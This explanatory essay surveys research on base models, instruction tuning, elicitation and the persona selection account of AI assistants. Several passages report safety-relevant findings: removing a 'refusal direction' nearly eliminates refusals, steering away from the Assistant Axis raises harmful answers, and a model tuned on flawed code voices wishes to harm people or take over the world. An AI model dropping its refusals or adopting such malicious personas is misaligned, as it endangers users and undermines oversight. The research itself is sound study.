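The results started a dispute about contamination. Critics doubted that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were pure base models. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, says that the company mixed instruction data into pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, and used those earlier models to write some of the new training text. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content, which might have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. Others replied that both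 companies had still used ordinary next-token prediction. The critics agreed, but objected to the idea that the models had learned to predict the *internet*, since some of the text came from other models or from private sets of instructions.

Older models show that refusing harmful requests doesn't require training on chatbot transcripts. LLaMA 1's web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, trained on an open corpus called the Pile that also predates ChatGPT, refused 13%. It refused 100% when its prompt opened with a description of a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, although many of these responses were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. People often write "Sorry, I can't help with that" online, and the label "assistant" suggests a persona who is more likely to decline a harmful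 order than, say, a villain's henchman.

Chatbot text may still have changed how the newer models refuse. A "refusal direction" is the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the base models' states raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma, even when the direction came from the chat version, so the base and chat models seem to share a mechanism. Removing it made little difference in LLaMA 1, whose refusals were also short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. These differences fit the idea that the newer base models learned their manner of refusing from chatbots, but LLaMA 1 is also a generally weaker model, which could explain them too.

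### Models trained only on old text

The training data for LLaMA 1 and Pythia still included forums and help pages, where people often answer questions. Training only on historical text excludes these too. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, but leaves making such models conversational to others. Two larger projects did this in 2026.

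*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Existing instruction data would have given it modern knowledge and a modern idea of how a chatbot should behave, so the team made its own. They extracted requests and responses from books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and tuned the model on these. They then used a form of DPO, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging the responses. Claude's average rating of the model's instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of tuning used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The team acknowledges that AI feedback left modern traces. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after receiving it.

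Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, gave modern models less influence over the answers. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books. For instruction tuning, they built each response from a historical passage, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude then wrote an instruction to fit each response, and people checked it. This produced about 1,000 examples, including a few dialogues from catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates. For a larger set, the team trained TypewriterLM itself to write an instruction for a given response, and kept 287,860 pairs.

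Luo and colleagues then described historical events to both projects' models and asked them to explain each event and give its year. The table covers events before each model's cutoff date.

| Model | Correct information about the event | Correct information and year |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| talkie, tuned | 53.3% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 1,000 examples | 20.5% | 3.6% |
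| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 6.2% |

TypewriterLM's score for correct information more than tripled after tuning on about 1,000 examples, which can hardly have taught it facts about a large number of events. The base model had probably learned many of these facts already but did not produce them when continuing the question. This matches older accounts of base models, even though TypewriterLM's corpus contains almost no text from the age of chatbots. Talkie improved more, but its result is harder to interpret because its tuning data included encyclopedias. The scoring also measured only correct content, so it doesn't distinguish failed attempts to answer from continuations that weren't attempts at all.

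Modern wording puts these models at a disadvantage. When the researchers rewrote the questions from a test of everyday common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. But TypewriterLM's base and tuned versions received the same questions about historical events, so wording alone can't explain the gap between them.

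Both corpora also contain some later text. Talkie can refer to the United Nations, and TypewriterLM produced a response about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that response to a serial that began before 1913, which the library had catalogued under its first year. Old books also contain questions with answers. Catechisms consist almost entirely of them, and cookbooks follow the name of each dish with directions for making it. These books contain many kinds of request and response, but each kind has its own subject and layout. They offer few examples of a single speaker who will explain a theorem, draft a letter and suggest a dessert for anyone who asks.

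Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, using the same design and amount of computation but text from the modern web. They compared the two on knowledge, numeracy and language understanding. The team's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers both base models for controlled comparisons, so anyone could run a more direct test by giving them the same bare requests, in period and modern wording, and counting how many each one answers.

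### Still a prediction

A model trained on many answered questions still answers by predicting text, and changing the layout around a question can show this. In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of the problems when given them bare and none when given them inside the R1 template. Some of that drop may come from answers in a format that the marking program could not read. A model that follows instructions should solve a problem in either layout. Even answering every bare question is therefore weaker evidence of instruction following than it seems, because that may be the layout that most closely matches the model's training text.

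The term "base model" describes which stages of training a model has been through, but developers now use some of the same text in different stages. The Tulu 3 examples in Olmo 3's midtraining were made for instruction tuning, and both stages train the model to predict the next token. Whether the result counts as a base model depends on which stage its developers say the examples belong to. The lists of further requests that GPT-3 produced are still good evidence about models trained on similar text. To find out whether a newer base model will answer a request, one has to know what text it was trained on last, which few developers disclose, or test it on bare requests in several layouts.

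## What instruction tuning changes

A base model may not answer a bare request, but after instruction tuning it almost always does. Tuning may teach the network which answer belongs to which request, or the network may have already learned this from ordinary text, in which case tuning only makes answers probable enough to appear. Good answers from a tuned model fit either explanation, so researchers have removed parts of the tuning data to see what the model can still do.

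### The tuning objective

In the pretraining loss defined earlier, every token of a passage counts:

pretraining loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Instruction tuning uses pairs, each with a request x and a response y. Usually only the tokens of the response count:

tuning loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Developers average this over all the pairs. The network reads the request but is not penalized for predicting it badly. The logarithm, teacher forcing and gradient descent are the same as in pretraining. The main change is the data, in which a good answer follows every request and then the text ends. In the photosynthesis example, an answer followed 20% of the time, so the base model with the lowest loss gave an answer a probability of 0.20. On tuning data, the lowest loss requires a probability close to 1.

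The sum in the tuning loss is the logarithm of p(y | x), the probability of the whole response given the request. It splits into two terms:

log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

The first term measures how probable the response is when the model is given no request. It is high for text with the usual tone, length and layout of an answer. The second term measures how much this particular request raises that probability. Ordinary tuning can improve both terms, so a lower loss does not show which changed.

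### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens in all. Most pairs came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

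Human judges compared responses to 300 new prompts and rated the tuned model's as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. It matched or beat DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. It also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. When the researchers checked 50 of its responses themselves, 44 met the requirements of the prompt. So did 16 of its 20 responses to prompts in formats absent from the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine.

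These results show that tuning needs little data, but that is only indirect evidence about what tuning teaches. The team trained on its examples up to ten times, and a large network might learn a new general rule, such as "answer what comes before the marker", from a thousand clear cases.

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing the individual tokens that base and tuned models favor. They had a tuned model write a response, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's text so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 requests, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's size were among the tokens that both models ranked first. Many of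 the differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", which open a polite reply, introduce a warning or lead into a closing reminder. The models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

The comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is on its own, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model has already steered. A base model that starts with another exercise never reaches the sentence about the Chihuahua. Disagreement on 22.3% of tokens is also a lot, since it means the base model would have ranked a different token first about 45 times in a 200-token response. Even a small number of changes can require a lot of knowledge. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* gives the example of a weak chess program that may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, though finding and correcting the other 5% could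 be very hard.

### Answers without their requests

If tuning has to teach the link between instructions and responses, a model tuned on responses alone should fail to follow instructions. Hewitt recalls trying this as an extreme case of poor instructions, expecting nonsense, to confirm that it didn't work.

In experiments published in 2024, Hewitt and colleagues used two base models with 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-2-7B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B. They tuned the models on responses from the *LIMA* data, each placed after an empty request in the usual template. This *response tuning* trains the first term of the split above, and the data contain no example of the second. For comparison, they also tuned the same base models on complete pairs of requests and responses. A language model then judged which of two responses was better, with a correction for length because such judges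 tend to favour long answers.

The untuned Llama won 2.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned one. After response tuning, it won 43.3%, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. For OLMo, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%. The program always took the most probable token, so response tuning had made the tokens of an answer the most probable ones at each step, rather than just making answers appear occasionally.

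Two features of the data might still have taught the models the link between requests and responses. The template labels its turns "user" and "assistant", which already suggest a request and a reply. With the labels "A" and "B" instead, the response-tuned Llama still had a win rate of 41.8%. Some responses also begin by restating the request, which effectively makes them request-response pairs. The team found 99 of these among 1,030 responses and had GPT-4 rewrite them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate stayed at 43.3%, although it varied more between training runs.

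In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) ran similar experiments on four newer base models and asked people to rate the responses to 805 requests. The table shows the share raters found acceptable. Dolly is a set of 15,000 pairs written by people.

| Base model | Untuned | *LIMA*, responses only | *LIMA*, pairs | Dolly, responses only | Dolly, pairs |
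|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1% | 83% | 86% | 81% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 96% | 96% | 89% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 87% | 93% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 92% | 95% | 84% | 98% |

Response tuning accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The pairs still help, especially with Dolly. When An and colleagues read the cases where people preferred the model tuned on pairs, they found that it had often chosen a format better suited to the request. So the model seems to learn from the pairs which kind of answer a given kind of request calls for.

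The training texts don't even have to be written as responses. The same team tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, after GPT-4o had made them more readable and adjusted their tone. The model then answered a wide range of requests in a concise style like that of the passages. Leaving out the requests also works in a prompt, without changing any weights. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt for base models that contained example requests and answers, and deleting the requests hardly changed the scores.

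Refusals are a harder test, because the model has to notice something about the request before it can decline it. An and colleagues tuned Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 ordinary responses and 500 refusals, leaving out the requests. When the ordinary responses came from Alpaca, a set written by GPT-4, the model refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 92% after tuning on pairs of requests and responses. When they came from Dolly, it refused only 65%, compared with 93%. Tuning without pairs sometimes taught the link from request to refusal much less well, even though each refusal named the rule that the request had broken and so gave the model a fair idea of when to refuse.

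### Ranking an answer first without writing it

Given a request, a base model tends to assign a higher probability to a good response to that request than to a good response to a different one. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often this holds for random pairs from the Alpaca data, where guessing would succeed half the time. Instruction tuning did not raise the success rate, which went from 80.4% to 77.4% for Llama and from 74.5% to 74.3% for OLMo.

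This measure is crude because a long text is nearly always less probable than a short one, so a one-word answer to the wrong question can score higher than a correct three-paragraph explanation. The true match is therefore probably better than 80% in both models. The test also can't detect whether a model has learned to give better answers, since it only compares responses that someone else wrote.

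Even if a base model ranks a suitable answer above responses to other requests, it may not produce that answer, because a copy of the request or another exercise may be more probable. The calculation below, which uses invented probabilities, shows how tuning can change this without changing how good responses rank against each other. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe. Everything the base model might write falls into three classes: suitable recipes, good responses to other requests (a biography, say), and everything else, such as further requests. Suppose tuning makes every good response, whichever request it answers, 1,000 times as probable relative to everything else.

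| What follows the request | Before | Weight after multiplying | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.0200 | 20.00 | 0.949 |
| A good response to another request | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Everything else | 0.9799 | 0.98 | 0.046 |

Before tuning, the model is 200 times as likely to write a tiramisu recipe as a biography, but it writes the recipe only 2% of the time. After tuning, the ratio is still 200 to 1, but the model writes the recipe 95% of the time. Tuning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which adds no information about tiramisu beyond what the base model already had. It only makes text that isn't an answer much less likely.

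This is a simplification, because real tuning changes different responses by different amounts. But it explains why response tuning can succeed and predicts where it should fail. If the base model preferred the recipe by only 2 to 1, the same multiplication would produce the wrong response about a third of the time.

### Poems, arithmetic and chess

In the calculation, tuning raised the probability of good responses of every kind. Hewitt and colleagues next tuned the two 7-billion-parameter models on five narrow tasks. Each task used a single kind of response, which would be wrong for most requests. They compared each result with a model tuned on the *LIMA* pairs.

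| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs from descriptions | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems with solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

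A model tuned only on poems mostly answers requests instead of responding to everything with a poem. When asked how the US states got their names, the Llama model tuned on recipes listed states with an explanation for each. The answer began with a hyphen, as all the recipes in its training data did, but it contained no ingredients. The model tuned on arithmetic answered most requests in ordinary prose, then ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data did. It followed the style of those solutions closely only when the request resembled an arithmetic problem.

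The tiramisu figures suggest a possible reason. Dividing the weight of "everything else" by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying the weights of all the good responses by 1,000, because only the ratios matter. Tuning on poems does not train the model to favour biographies, but it does make further requests and stray pieces of the template less probable after the marker that opens a response. A biography may then be the most probable text that remains. Poems become likely mainly after requests for poems.

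The chess-tuned models were the exception, answering nearly everything with a game, including the question about the states. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If "1. e4" opens a large share of the training responses, the model can learn to write it regardless of the request, and after "1. e4" the only plausible continuation is chess. The prompts may also matter, since the poetry prompts included the words "Write a poem called" before the title, while the chess prompts contained only two ratings and no instruction.

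The 23% win rate from poems is still far below the 43% from the responses in *LIMA*, so general examples teach something that poems do not. Surprisingly, though, narrow examples with the wrong form reach about half of *LIMA*'s win rate.

### Three handwritten rules

So many kinds of tuning produce answers that the required change may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change themselves, with no training at all. At each step, their program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a factor and rescales the results to sum to 1:

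p(w | text) = p_base(w | text) · p_rules(w | text) / Z

Here Z is the sum over the vocabulary. Three rules give each token a score s, and the factor is proportional to e^s.

The first rule makes the model stop by giving the token that ends the text a score of 15i/250, where i is the number of tokens written so far. After 50 tokens, this makes ending the response about 20 times as probable as under the base model, relative to the other tokens, and after 100 tokens about 400 times. Hewitt explains that base models tend to write for too long because the end of the text becomes their top choice far too late.

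The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout. The angle bracket, which appears in the template's markers, gets −4, which makes it about 55 times less probable and stops the model from copying the template. The word "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because base models often use them to begin a needless refusal or an "I don't know". The exclamation mark and a few tokens that format lists and headings get +1.

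The third rule gives every token already used a score of −1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. During development, Hewitt noticed that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

The base Llama with all three rules won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned one, about as many as the best model tuned on a single task. Each rule mattered when the other two were in place:

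| Rules applied to Llama-2-7B | Wins |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| Without the rule that ends the text | 10.4% |
| Without the fixed changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |
| Without the penalty on used tokens | 14.3% |

None of the rules contains any information about tiramisu or US states. The third does use the words of the request, but not their meaning. The paper describes this rule as a penalty on words in the response, but its printed code starts counting at the user's message or earlier. Words from the request therefore become less probable too, which directly discourages the model from repeating the request, one of the most common ways base models fail.

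The adapted model was not very good. The team printed three unselected sample answers and judged only one to be really good, an explanation of kickball for someone about to play. The researchers chose the rules and weights by hand, using a separate set of 56 requests to see what worked. Hewitt doubts that models tuned on poems learn anything like these rules. But the experiment shows that a simple change can produce a fair number of answers, which makes it less surprising that several unrelated kinds of tuning do so.

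### How far the results reach

A language model judged all of Hewitt and colleagues' comparisons, and such judges can favor style over substance. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the *LIMA* pairs and another on 1,000 arithmetic problems. The first solved 14.7% of new problems and the second 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the first model's solutions in 84.4% of comparisons and the second's in 0.24%. On questions that required combining several facts, however, the same judge preferred the more accurate model. The win rates for response tuning could therefore partly reflect a chatbot's style, which a model can readily learn from responses alone.

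The human ratings and the tests with fixed answers in An and colleagues' study make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. Given eight worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B solved 49.3% of arithmetic problems after response tuning on *LIMA* and 50.6% after tuning on the pairs. The untuned model solved 55.7%, so neither kind of tuning improved its arithmetic.

The base models may also have seen chatbot conversations in pretraining, in which case the link came from instruction data after all. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama-2. The developers of OLMo-7B say that they did not intentionally include instruction data, and response tuning worked about equally well on it. TypewriterLM, trained on text published up to 1913, also gave far more correct information about past events after tuning on about 1,000 examples. An and colleagues suggest that base models learn the link from question-and-answer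 pages such as those on Stack Exchange. Such pages would not count as contamination, since they are the kind of ordinary text the model is supposed to have learned from.

Most of the requests were also easy, because a fluent paragraph on the right subject was a fair answer. Requests with several conditions might reveal differences that these tests miss. An example is a request for a recipe without nuts, for six people, in exactly four steps, with no step longer than twelve words. Suppose one model meets any single condition 95% of the time and another 85%, independently of the other conditions. The difference is hard to notice on a request with one condition, but with ten, the first model meets all of them about 60% of the time and the second about 20%.

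These models are small by 2026 standards, and each experiment used a single template. Instruction following, as defined earlier, also requires the model to answer when the layout changes, so a model that has learned to write an answer after one particular marker could score well in these experiments without following instructions.

### Elicitation and new learning

The argument over the superficial alignment hypothesis turns on the difference between *elicitation*, which makes an existing ability show reliably, and learning a new one. Raghavendra and colleagues think that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They tuned several Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data and found that performance P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

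P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under such a law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by the same factor. The law fitted performance on arithmetic, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following, though instruction following improved less predictably. The team then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 arithmetic problems.

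This is good evidence that tuning can do more than set a format, but weaker evidence that it adds new ability. The team partly concedes this when it says that models may be learning to apply their reasoning effectively. Llama-3-8B reached 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 problems, which is lower than the 55.7% An and colleagues got from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B with eight worked examples and no tuning. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it is possible that the first thousand problems taught Llama little arithmetic that it could not already do.

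Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the question into one about quantities. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task, if the program can use the model's weights for free:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

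The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of tuning examples or some changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

The limits are often very low. The team took Olmo 3 as it was before the midtraining stage that adds instruction data. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter version to 72.2% on arithmetic, while the untuned models in the study had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. To reach 78.4%, the team needed about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. So both sides have a point: the first large gain takes very little information, and the last few points take far more. (The researchers count only the finished program.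 They don't count the data and computation they used to find it.)

They also tested instruction following with IFEval, a set of requests whose conditions code can check, such as a minimum number of words. The test is easier than it sounds, since an Olmo 3 network with random weights, adapted by the same methods, scored 26.6%. The best score they reached with the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model was 68.5%, which required a program of about 3 megabytes. After full post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made almost no difference, as expected if the program only elicits an ability the model already has.

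Results for a smaller model, SmolLM3, fit the elicitation explanation less well. The team's best IFEval score with the pretrained version was 49.6%, compared with 70.5% after post-training. Post-training may have added something that no short program could bring out. But the post-training data included training examples for IFEval, so practice on this kind of test may explain part of the increase.

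#### What reinforcement learning could add

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful responses, so people often credit it with discovering abilities that imitation can't teach. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that this depends on how far training lets the model move from where it started. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model p₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and multiplied by a number β. With a reward R for each response, the best possible result is

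q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z

The tiramisu calculation applies here too, but now the reward sets the factor. Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the starting model wrote a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, the trained model will write one 96% of the time, but if the starting model succeeded once in a billion attempts, the trained model will succeed only about once in 45,000.

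The first case would look like a new ability on any test that allows only one attempt. It is elicitation in Li and Liu's sense, because the starting model could already produce the proof within a realistic number of attempts. A researcher who sampled 1,000 proofs from the starting model would have a 63% chance of finding a correct one. In the second case, nobody would find one. Li and Liu call it *capability creation* when training brings such responses within reach. This requires a source of candidates that the starting model would practically never write, such as a search procedure, a tool or new information.

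By this definition, instruction tuning can create abilities too. Examples from a stronger model may contain solutions that the weaker one would never have produced. Li and Liu therefore reject the common view that imitation only elicits existing abilities while reinforcement learning discovers new ones.

Li and Liu suggest that much instruction following belongs to the easiest case, in which the base model already produces the behaviour reliably and training only stabilises it. The experiments on untuned models don't quite support this. People found at most 6% of those models' responses acceptable, so the models could produce suitable answers but rarely did. Such answers fit better in what Li and Liu call the tails of the distribution, where reweighting can make a rare response the usual one.

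Long chains of reasoning may be different. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right 10% of the time, it completes the proof once in ten billion attempts, even though no single step is very unlikely. *LIMA* and the token counts of Lin and colleagues provide little evidence about such tasks because they mainly tested ordinary chat. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models is in a small set of stylistic tokens, but reports evidence that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

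## The assistant as one persona among many

The responses that developers use for instruction tuning mostly come from one kind of speaker, who is polite, well informed and willing to help. A network trained on them may learn both that answers follow requests and what sort of person is answering. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a theory based on this idea, the *persona selection model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, as in the earlier simulator accounts, and post-training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant.

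The name "Claude" can refer to the network, to the character whose turns it writes, or to the product that shows those turns to users. In the office story about Linda and David, it is David, not the network that wrote him, who wants the vice-president's job. Marks and colleagues likewise readily attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant character but are much more cautious about attributing them to the network.

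If instruction following is a trait of the Assistant character, the network should follow instructions when it writes the Assistant's turn but not when it writes other text. If post-training changed the network as a whole, it should follow instructions in other text too.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

The theory reuses the mixture formula, with z now standing for the kind of character the Assistant might be. Before post-training, the possibilities include helpful, rude and manipulative Assistants. A training pair with request x and response y changes their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

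p(z | x, y) = p(z) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

Characters likely to give that response become more probable, and others become less so. Marks and colleagues say the result is still a range of possible Assistants, so the text of a conversation can shift that range further.

Their main evidence is that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to complete simple programs with code that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. The invented figures below show how Bayes' rule could explain this.

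| The Assistant might be | Before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After one flawed example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competent helper | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| A careless programmer | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.846 | 0.120 |
| A saboteur | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.077 | 0.880 |

A saboteur would probably also wish people harm in conversations about medicine or politics. But if the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might well write it, so the same response is almost no evidence of which character the Assistant is. Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues cite a finding that models did not become broadly malicious when they were trained on the same flawed code with prompts that requested it.

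Models can also take on personas that aren't malicious. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. Another model was trained on many statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of anyone doing so.

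One critic objected that the theory could have explained the flawed-code experiment just as easily if the model had stayed friendly, since most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. The table partly supports this objection, because the careless programmer is by far the most probable character after one example. But careless programmers make mistakes only some of the time, and every completion in this training data had a flaw. One author replied that the flaws looked deliberate, and that the theory predicts only that the model will be more malicious than it was before training. The critic admitted that the bird names were harder to dismiss.

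Malicious answers are rare even in the trained models, a point conceded in the same reply. Taken literally, the formula implies that after a handful of examples the Assistant would almost certainly be a saboteur, unless other characters fit the data better, such as a cheerful teacher who collects bad code. The Bayesian account therefore predicts the direction of the change much better than its size. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version, in which all fine-tuning works like an update on evidence, somewhat too strong. The critic also wanted surprising predictions made in advance, and these are still mostly lacking.

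### Traits that exist before post-training

If post-training works with characters from pretraining, the network should represent their traits before post-training starts. Researchers look for such traits with *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They have a model answer questions as, say, an evil character and then as a harmless one, average its internal states over each set of answers, and subtract:

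v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

Researchers can make the output more evil by adding a multiple of v to the network's states while it writes, which they call *steering*. They used the same kind of subtraction to find the refusal direction in base and chat models. Chen and colleagues found that both prompts and training data can move a model along these directions.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland looked for the origin of these vectors in copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved at 17 points in pretraining. Because a base model doesn't reliably take on a role when told to, they described a character called Alex, who meant to cause harm, and had the model continue a situation involving him. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect after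 about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the model after post-training was complete.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Their experiment supports the weaker claim that a tuned network still responds to directions from pretraining. It does not show that post-training works by moving the network along those directions. It also covers only four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in two families of models. In Apertus, one of the two families, vectors for evil taken before the model had seen 13 trillion tokens of pretraining data had almost no effect on the tuned model.

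Two other studies find continuity between base and tuned models. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), classifiers that read emotion from a network's internal states worked as well on base models as on tuned ones. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effects of persona attributes before and after further training. The effects mostly kept their direction, but their average size ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's. In Olmo 3, instruction tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks, so post-training evidently does not just strengthen or weaken all traits together.

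### The Assistant Axis

These vectors describe single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant as a whole in three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answered 240 questions under each of five descriptions of the role, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model removed the answers that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the role-playing model's internal states over the rest.

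They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. When the models answered as themselves, their average state was only 3% of the range from the consultants' end. On the other leading directions, it was at least 27% from either end. Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the average state for these default answers minus the average state for the roles.

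Steering along the axis changed who seemed to be speaking. When the researchers told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. Steered moderately away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. It was still answering the question, and it followed the instruction to be an economist more fully than before. So a model can lose the Assistant's identity, at least to this degree, and still do what a user asks. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

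To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, more speakers who called themselves friendly or helpful, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis was therefore already associated with helpful professionals in the base models, and Lu and colleagues think it became associated with being an AI later.

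They also fed the tuned Gemma's role-played answers to the base Gemma and found nearly the same leading directions. This is weaker evidence that the base model had organised its characters this way on its own, because the tuned model wrote the text. Its answers as a consultant differ from its answers as a ghost, and any network that models text well should represent that difference.

Post-training seems to hold the model only loosely at the Assistant's end of the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near that end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Qwen was more likely to answer a harmful request when earlier turns had moved it further away. The role also mattered, since Qwen gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel at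 a similar distance. Lu and colleagues then modified Qwen and Llama so that their states could not fall below a set point on the axis. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability, including the instruction-following test IFEval.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams. Jack Lindsey, who developed the persona selection model with two coauthors, also co-wrote the papers on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis. This overlap makes the EPFL results more valuable.

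### A poem about cats

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat markers. In an ordinary chat, the model could easily do this. Here it closed a quotation mark after "cats" and continued with brackets and settings, including a Python version number. It had apparently treated the sentence as part of the file behind a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with program code. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models usually write like base models outside a chat, but they give only one example and don't report how often this happens.

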